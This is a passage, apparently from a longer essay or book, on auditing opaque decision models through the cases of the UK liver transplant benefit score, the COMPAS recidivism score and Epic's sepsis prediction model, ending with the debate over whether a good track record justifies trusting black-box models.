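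Many patients did not know that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues retell a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions whom the formula ranked. Health officials repeatedly told her that she would not understand the calculation. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and used altered cases to audit how the score treated people her age.

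In 2024 Attia and a larger group, including Rowe and Harrison, made the comparison on a bigger scale. They took the ages and blood results of patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, filled in the other factors with representative synthetic data, and calculated scores. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete results and were ill enough to join the list. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill, as both groups had a median of 56 on the UK's standard severity scale, which uses only blood tests.

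| Median forecast | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60 to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers used for comparison, did not favor either age group.

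The two forecasts with a transplant are almost the same, so nearly all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. The cap is one reason they are so similar, since most recipients survive five years whatever their age. The transplant model also distinguishes poorly between patients. Given two patients, its updated version correctly predicts which one will do better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit.

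The cap therefore puts the older patient first only in combination with the waiting-list forecast. If both invented patients had one year to live without a transplant, the 30-year-old would lead by 3.7 counted years to 3.3. Extending the cap modestly might not change the order either. With the original figures, the 60-year-old would still lead if the score counted ten years, and the 30-year-old would overtake only at about 16 years.

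In the 2021 replay, the version that the working unit recommended gave livers to 64% of patients aged 60 or over, up from 54% in reality, and to 35% of those aged 17 to 49, down from 41%. The statisticians expected this shift and attributed it to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who are older on average. A liver specialist quoted in the *Financial Times* overstated the effect by saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. In the replay, 78 of the 205 patients aged 17 to 39 received livers.

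### Fewer deaths and a redesign

The main argument for the score is that fewer people have died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the 2024 paper by its developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that in the first two years mortality on the list fell significantly and survival from the day of listing improved, with no harm to survival after transplant. The developers had chosen the score by fitting the models and then simulating the allocation of livers to a separate group of patients, ranked by need, by expected survival after transplant, or by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the fewest deaths and the most years of life.

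Such simulations are partly circular. Some patients who actually received a liver do not get one in the replay, and nobody knows when they would have died without it. In the 2021 replays, the statisticians estimated the date with a waiting-list model. If that model underestimates young people's risk of dying, it will rank them too low and also undercount the resulting deaths. All 14 versions tested in 2021 produced fewer deaths and removals than the 61 that actually occurred, but that comparison depends on these estimates.

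The observed fall in deaths does not have this problem, though the score may not account for all of it. On the day the new score took effect, a national list also replaced the allocation of livers to centers by region. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers. Results have also varied more since the change. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded figures between 6% and 12%, depending on the period. A count of deaths also can't settle the complaint about age, because it gives a death at 30 the same weight as a death at 65.

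In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, asked for the calculation to be peer-reviewed and transparent, to put more emphasis on years gained after the fifth, and to consider patients' quality of life while they wait. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

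PSC Support's *NLOS* response to the draft review, published that September, says the committee proposed a score based on need, no use of age as an "unadjusted variable", an appeals process, and a tool people could use to calculate scores. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Rowe would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. The policy in force from October 2025 still ranked patients by benefit and used their age.

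Switching from benefit to need would not by itself close the age gap, because the gap comes mainly from the forecast of need. Much depends on what adjusting for age means. Narayanan and colleagues suggest better data, or a constraint that keeps the age distribution of recipients near one that society would accept. They prefer either to removing age from the formula, though they concede that removing it is easier to defend to the public.

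### What altered patients could not explain

Scoring patients with altered details showed how the formula treated cancer and age, and the published definition revealed the five-year cap. Neither method could explain why the records had produced these forecasts. Part of the reason for the cancer forecasts is in the statisticians' own papers, and it has little to do with the disease.

The original waiting-list models included the year in which a patient joined the list. They had no weights for the years in which new patients would join, so the builders assigned new patients to the earliest year in the records, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The formula therefore gave new patients without cancer the risk of the most dangerous year, since the hazard ratios for later years ranged from 0.21 to 0.80 relative to 2006. It gave new cancer patients the risk of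 a fairly safe year, with hazard ratios of 1.96 for 2010 and 2.56 for 2011 relative to 2009, though each year had fewer than 180 cancer patients and the estimates are very uncertain.

When the statisticians assigned cancer patients to 2011 instead and changed nothing else, the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first rose from 26 to 104. Both replays used the same training cases and fitted weights. An outsider with the calculator could have measured cancer patients' disadvantage precisely but could not have told how much of it came from the choice of year.

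The 2022 version depends even more on the builders' judgment. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the records contain little evidence about five-year survival without a transplant. The working unit replaced both waiting-list baseline curves with ones derived from published research. The new cancer curve, for example, uses a 2011 study of patients who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never got one. The unit also rejected six candidate versions because they ranked cancer patients first too rarely or too often. The statisticians estimated that the version it recommended would yield about 5% fewer years of life than the existing score (3,886 against 4,086), with almost the same number of deaths. Someone with every record in the registry could not reconstruct this score without also knowing those decisions.

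Refitting also introduced an oddity. In the updated model for patients without cancer, the hazard ratio for being in the hospital fell from 0.98 to 0.55, as though being there nearly halved the risk of dying on the list. The new ratio was statistically significant by the unit's test, and it lowered the priority of hospital patients from October 2022 until May 2023, when NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight to zero after discussion in its monitoring committee.

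No comparable explanation is available for age. Older patients may really die much sooner than younger ones with the same blood results. But doctors were choosing whom to transplant throughout the years the records cover, and a patient who receives a liver drops out of the waiting-list data. If doctors quickly transplanted young patients who began to deteriorate, the young patients left on the list would be the stable ones, and waiting would look safer for young patients than it was. To correct for this, the statisticians gave extra weight to the remaining patients who most resembled those transplanted, but that correction can use only the factors in the model. A doctor's impression that a young patient was failing faster than the blood tests suggested would have affected who got a liver, and it may not be in the registry.

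## COMPAS: reconstructing a secret score from its outputs

NHS Blood and Transplant published its liver formula but kept the patient records closed. The vendor of COMPAS, a US score that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, keeps both the full weights and the training cases secret. Outsiders also could not submit invented defendants to COMPAS, so they had less than black-box access. They had a file of real defendants from one Florida county, with each person's score and later arrests. They used it to work out how the formula treats age and race.

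### The Florida file

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its vendor, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, describes it as a tool to support decisions about placing offenders in the community. Judges, parole officers and some jails use it. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examined one of those jails, in New Mexico, in 2026.

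The full questionnaire has 137 items, some of them about work, drug use and family. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the other items assess a person's needs. But an input can summarize several answers. The software calculates a raw score, then converts it to a scale of 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 5 or more count as medium or high risk. COMPAS gives one score for reoffending in general and another for violent crime.

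*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at ProPublica, a news organization, used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The outcome label was a new arrest within two years, which misses undetected crimes and depends on the person being out of custody.

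For 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up, the score correctly predicted whether they would reoffend about 65% of the time. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This comparison uses only the scores and outcomes, so it holds whatever the formula contains.

ProPublica also tested whether race affected the scores of otherwise similar people. It fitted a logistic regression that used race, sex, number of prior offenses, type of charge, later reoffending and age group (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45) to predict who got a medium or high score. The weight on being black was +0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend, the predicted chance of a medium or high score was 18% if he was white and 26% if he was black. ProPublica's statement that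 black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison.

### Finding the age curve

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, started from the vendor's guide for practitioners, which prints the violent score as a sum. With the weights numbered for clarity, it is:

raw violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

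The guide doesn't give the weights or the rules for combining answers into the last three inputs. But only the two age terms can lower a score, so the lowest score among 30-year-olds should belong to someone first arrested at 30 who has the lowest possible result on everything else. Only age contributes to that person's score. On a graph of raw scores against age, the lower edge of the points should show the effect of age. If the printed formula is right, that edge is a straight line that falls by w₁ + w₂ per year.

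The edge is a curve that flattens with age. For the violent score, each extra year of age lowers the edge by 0.205 points up to about age 22, by 0.070 until about 34, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that, so a year matters about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The curve for the general score is gentler, with slopes from 0.056 down to 0.021. Rudin and colleagues fitted each curve to about 100 people with no known criminal history, after removing a few whose recorded ages looked wrong.

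This method can work without the answers missing from the file, even if those answers are related to age. But at nearly every age, the file must contain someone with the lowest possible result on every other input. Rudin and colleagues could check this fairly well for criminal history. Only the vendor could check it for the 12 questions on work and education and the 10 on drug use, because the file had none of them. If hardly any 18-year-olds get the lowest result on work and education, since few have a steady job, the edge at 18 would sit above the true age effect, and a straight line could look like a curve.

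Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the vendor. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the printed formula a "clearly informal description" in a guide where "appropriate variable transformations" were out of place. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that it is an equation and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it as one. They read the reply as a sign that the actual formula transforms age. That seems fair, but the reply does not confirm their particular curve.

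Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues pointed out in reply that defendants do not. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to that secrecy in the Loomis case.

### What happened to the race finding

Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely helped. For the general score, it reduced the best model's typical error from 0.521 points to 0.506. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known.

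ProPublica's regression could have found a larger effect because its age groups were so broad. Suppose the general score depended only on age, and that in the 25-to-45 group every black defendant was 27 and every white defendant was 30. The age curve would give the black defendants 0.17 more points. A regression that recorded only the age group would attribute the difference to race. Race and age are in fact correlated in the Broward file. (A preprint of the paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version correctly describes the three groups.)

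This removes much of the support for ProPublica's claim about otherwise similar defendants, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. An error of half a point is large when aging from 18 to 60 changes the score by only about 1.6 points. Something else accounts for much of the score, and it may well include the missing answers about work and drugs. The gap between 45% and 23% is also unaffected. Rudin and colleagues respond to that gap by arguing that a model using only age would be as unfair by the same measure.

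Rudin and colleagues had expected criminal history to explain most of the remainder, but it explained little. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violent recidivism score. It is impossible to tell from the file whether a clerk mistyped his answers or the formula gives his record little weight. The weak relationship was partly due to the auditors counting charges, when Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula counts arrests. After switching to arrests, the auditors found a somewhat clearer relationship with the general score.

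### Two models of the same defendants

A more common way to study a hidden score is to build a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) trained one additive model to predict each defendant's COMPAS score and another, on the same people and factors, to predict who reoffended. Both models are sums of readable curves, like the one Caruana had used for pneumonia, so an auditor can subtract one from the other, factor by factor, and see where COMPAS departs from the recorded outcomes.

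The researchers first tried the method on scores whose contents were public. A simple score for weapon possession, designed for New York police stops, adds 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for two other circumstances. The surrogate recovered these weights from a file with 40 factors and gave the other 37 zero. For a Chicago police score, the surrogate correctly separated the eight factors the police department said it used from eight the department said it didn't use.

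On COMPAS, the two models estimated similar effects for prior offenses but differed on race. The surrogate assigned black defendants higher risk, and white defendants lower risk, than the outcomes indicated. It also overstated the risk of women and understated that of men. But the surrogate copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on the 10-point scale, and more flexible models did no better.

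Tan and colleagues suspected that their data lacked some of the inputs COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drugs, and drug use also predicts arrest. Without those answers, the surrogate will make larger errors for some defendants, and the outcome model will tend to make larger errors for the same people. The sizes of the two models' errors should therefore be correlated. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, small but clearly above zero, while for three other scores it was close to zero. More data hardly helped the surrogate, as adding 3,000 people reduced its typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The test can't detect a missing input that raises scores but doesn't predict arrest.

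Missing inputs can also make a surrogate's explanations wrong. Suppose a secret score ignores age and adds 2 points for having no job, and that 60% of defendants under 25 have no job, compared with 20% of older ones. An auditor without employment data will find that younger defendants score 0.8 points higher on average. The surrogate will include an age effect of 0.8, which will improve its predictions. But an auditor who relied on it to tell an unemployed 22-year-old how to lower his score would say he has to wait three years, when he actually needs a job.

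Rudin and colleagues make this objection to the surrogate of Tan and colleagues, and the two reconstructions do conflict:

| Account of COMPAS | Effect of age | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, regression on scores | Higher under 25, lower over 45 | Black defendants score higher |
| Tan and colleagues, additive surrogate | Low at 18 and 19 | Black defendants score higher |
| Rudin and colleagues, lower edge | Highest at 18, then falling | Weak at most |

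All three used the Broward scores, though Rudin and colleagues added some probation records. The last two accounts are nearly opposite for 18- and 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues caution that only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, and suggest that COMPAS may handle combinations of age and other factors poorly. The lower-edge method handles the missing inputs better, but it depends on a few dozen people at each end of the age range and on an assumption nobody outside the company can check.

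### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a model that predicted reoffending exactly as well as COMPAS would not have to resemble it. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. On the Broward data its lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues spell out one such list, which predicts an arrest for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

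- male and aged 19 or 20
- aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses
- more than three prior offenses at any age

In January 2018 Dressel and Farid reported in *Science Advances* that a formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The vendor treated their finding of "virtually equal predictive accuracy" as praise for COMPAS. It also objected that the formula had not been tested on outside data and had probably overfitted. An outside test would be worthwhile, but a formula with two weights fitted to thousands of people has little room to overfit.

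People can also predict recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated another part of Dressel and Farid's study. Participants who were told after each guess whether it was right reached 64% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own logistic regression. Dawes's flat maximum helps explain why these accuracies are so close.

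These models' predictions for the same defendant can rest on very different reasons. For a 20-year-old man with no record, the rule list predicts an arrest because of his age and sex, but would no longer do so once he turned 21. The two-factor formula has no such cutoff and doesn't use sex. COMPAS might give him a high score because of his answers about work. For a 50-year-old with four prior offenses, the rule list ignores age, while the two-factor formula lets age offset the record.

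Two models can be similarly accurate and still disagree about most defendants. With yes-or-no predictions, they disagree whenever exactly one is wrong. The rule lists are wrong for 33.5% of defendants and COMPAS for 34.0%, so if they never erred on the same person, they would disagree about 67.5%. The real figure is surely much lower because both rely on age and criminal history, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that.

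One response is to study many good models together. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* (2022) generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from the Broward data to see how much the importance of race and five other factors varied among them. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who considered all models of a given type that imitate COMPAS well and found which depend most and least on race. For a secret score, this range of dependence is more informative than a single surrogate, but COMPAS may lie outside it if it uses inputs missing from the file.

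### What an attribution leaves open

If the vendor opened COMPAS to outside queries, an auditor might use feature attribution, which divides a model's output for one person among the inputs to describe how much each contributed. A popular method called SHAP compares the person's score with the average score over a reference group. Its attributions add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own term.

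*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties prevent attributions from reliably showing how the output would change if one input changed a little. An invented example shows why. Five models predict risk from the number of prior arrests alone, and the reference group has equal numbers of people with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 arrests. Each model's average predicted risk for the group is 30%. With only one factor, completeness makes the attribution equal to the person's predicted risk minus 30 percentage points.

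| Model | Risk (%) at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 arrests | Attribution for a person with 2 | Effect of one more arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | −10 |
| D | 10, 30, 40, 50, 20 | +10 | +10 |
| E | 10, 50, 40, 30, 20 | +10 | −10 |

The risk can be rising, flat or falling whether the attribution is zero or positive, although the table shows only two cases. This is because the attribution depends on predictions for people very different from the person in question, and in a flexible model those predictions can change while the predictions for similar people stay the same.

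The theorem extends this to models with many factors. An auditor might use a rule to decide from the attributions whether a model's output rises or falls with a factor. For any such rule, the worst success rate on rising models and the worst success rate on falling ones add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof assumes that the builder could have chosen from a rich class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. It doesn't apply if the auditor knows the model is linear, because the attributions then reveal the weights.

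Attributions can also mislead when the model is an ordinary one trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks of this kind, ten for each dataset. They used attributions to judge whether raising a factor would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that factor at all. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behavior near the case sometimes did better on tables of data, though not on images. Attributions would probably mislead less often for a score as simple as the vendor says COMPAS is.

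### Checking an explanation from outside

If the vendor supplied the explanations, an auditor would also have to ask whether they were true. The vendor would control both the model and the method used to explain it, and earlier research has shown that explanations can be made to mislead.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), asked how many cases an outsider would need to detect false explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold in a region around the person, such as "the model rates nearly everyone of about your age and record as high-risk." The auditor has a random sample of people, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and can check a rule only against others in the sample who fall within its region. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the fraction of the population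 in the region. If a region covered one person in 10,000, the 7,214 people in the Broward follow-up would include, on average, fewer than one person from that region.

Regions shrink quickly as factors are added. In one example, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of factors. With 20 factors, that is less than one case in a billion. Explanations based on a handful of factors can have much larger regions, so an auditor might be able to check them for a score with six inputs. The result does not cover SHAP, because SHAP's attributions don't correspond to a definite region. An explanation that passes the check might still mislead in other ways.

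Hansen (2023), in *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, doubts that audits should rely on explanation tools that treat the model as a black box when the stakes are high and interests conflict. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want a third-party auditor with fuller access to the model. For specific questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of changing the relevant input many times and recording the outputs. This altered-case method exposed the liver score's treatment of age and requires only black-box access.

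A New York prisoner came close to doing this with COMPAS by hand. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), he compared his results with those of other prisoners from similar backgrounds and found one whose answers differed from his only on question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Another prisoner was then reassessed, and when the answer to that question changed from yes to no, his score fell from 8 to 1.

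## The Epic sepsis model: judging a closed model by its results on new patients

Epic Systems sells medical record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it added a model to the software to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hospitals using the model knew each patient's score and what later happened to them, so they could test it far more directly than outsiders could test COMPAS. But they could not see the cases Epic had trained it on.

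### What Epic disclosed

The first version was a logistic regression. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculated a score from 0 to 100 from data in a patient's record, such as vital signs, test results and medication. Epic suggested alerting staff at a threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the three as anonymous and say only that the University of Michigan's medical center was not among them. A hospital that didn't know which health systems these were could hardly ask to review their confidential records.

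Epic denied that it was keeping the model secret. It told reporters that customers' administrators could see the full formula, its inputs, accuracy figures and information on training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher quoted in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, pointed out that the developer alone decides what goes into a confidential information sheet.

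How Epic defined sepsis in the training data turned out to matter a great deal. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic took its outcome label from billing codes for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. In effect, the model learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would have counted as not having it.

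### An outside test in Michigan

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published what they called the first independent validation of the model. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded scores the model produced after a patient met that definition.

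The Michigan researchers first measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who develop the condition above those who don't. They used the AUC, as in the evaluation of the pneumonia models. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

They also counted what would happen at an alert threshold of 6, the one their hospital used. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

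| Michigan, threshold of 6 | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in all, so 12% of its alerts were correct. Since 6.6% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis, those with an alert were roughly twice as likely as average to involve it. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 463 cases.

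Staff would have had to respond to alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alerts identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model by saying it would likely have identified the same 183 patients when others might have missed them. Epic also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than the 67% of cases already missed. The AUC would not change, because it covers every possible threshold.

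Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis. If Epic had halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUC would have stayed the same, but the calibration would have changed. Accurate risks would have become far too low, and risks that were twice as high as they should have been would have become correct.

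The table doesn't include the predicted risks, so it can't show calibration. For the hospitalizations with alerts, an average predicted risk of 12% would have matched the actual rate of sepsis, while an average of 36% would have been three times the actual rate. The Michigan researchers also checked calibration and judged it poor.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. The Michigan test changed the hospital, the outcome label and the timing at once, so it could not show how much each contributed to the lower AUC.

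### How a model can copy doctors' suspicions

An invented example shows why the timing of the scores matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. A model that gives a high score to everyone with a culture order and a low score to everyone else has an AUC of 0.87, counting ties as half, but its scores only reflect what the doctors already suspect. If an auditor uses only scores from before the orders, every patient has the same low score and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

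Kamran and colleagues applied this test to 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, and varied the cutoff. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

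| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis, so the differences come from timing. The AUC fell to 0.53 when the cutoff was the blood culture order alone, but only to 0.61 when it was the order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that her team suspects some of the model's inputs encode, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

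Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So 0.09 of the 0.15 fall in Epic's AUC might have happened to any model. The extra 0.06 is better evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' actions.

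The timing test needs only the scores, the outcomes and the times of the orders. The formula would have helped explain the result, since its inputs included antibiotics, which Kamran and colleagues suspect contributed to the poor performance. But an administrator could not have told from the formula how much accuracy the model would lose without antibiotics.

### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Epic also replaced its old outcome label with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function.

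Hospitals can also refit the new version to their own past patients, which means they have the training cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Epic still chose the inputs and the design, but the hospital group could examine the cases used to set its model's weights.

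Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local patients. The study covered 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025. For the last two columns below, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

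| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Threshold | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

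Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The results also leave out some of the earliest cases, because Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

The outcome label also limits the study. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if the records showed a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated was counted as not having it. The study can show whether the model gives high scores before doctors act, but not whether it finds patients whom doctors would never have noticed.

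In August 2025, 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original. TechTarget reports that a review by Northwell Health researchers, covering outside tests of Epic's tools published up to that month, found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Most of the sepsis model tests were presumably of the original version.

### Is a good record reason enough to trust?

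Researchers found that the first model performed poorly in Michigan without having to explain its weights. Some philosophers argue that medicine should judge opaque models in general this way. In 2019 Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also led to bad treatment. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London concluded that careful testing should come before explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models could lead to deaths.

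Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue more generally that if someone builds a readable program to explain an opaque one, users need a reason to believe that it describes the opaque program correctly. The readable program's output doesn't provide that reason. The conflicting reconstructions of COMPAS illustrate the difficulty. Durán and Jongsma propose that people can justifiably believe a model's outputs if there is good evidence from outside the model that it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

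They do not think reliability settles what a doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing a prediction and still have to decide, with the patient, whether treatment is worthwhile. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

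Whether to believe a model is reliable depends on the task. Epic's first model was fairly reliable at identifying patients with sepsis by the time they went home, with an AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay, but at Michigan it was useless for warning doctors before they suspected sepsis. People can also judge a model by its reputation instead of its past results. Durán and Jongsma call COMPAS "highly accurate" in a footnote, although it was right about only 65% of the defendants in the Florida file. Often there are few results to consult. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* describes a study of hospital models which found that only a third had been tested outside the setting where they were trained.

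A model that does well at one hospital may not do well at another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Even if the model still caught 33% of sepsis cases and gave false alarms to the same 17% of patients without sepsis, the share of correct alerts would fall from 12% to about 4% at a hospital where only 2% of patients had sepsis. With the revised model, a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. London's comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a model fitted to medical records can depend on when a hospital's staff tend to order blood tests, whereas lithium's effect does not.

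A model's overall score can also hide poor results for the patients who matter most. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 and found an AUC of 0.89. About two-thirds of these encounters involved emergency patients who went home without being admitted, hardly any of whom had sepsis. Ranking a very sick patient above someone well enough to go home is fairly easy. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. A hospital that wanted the model mainly for its wards would overestimate its performance if it relied on the overall figure.

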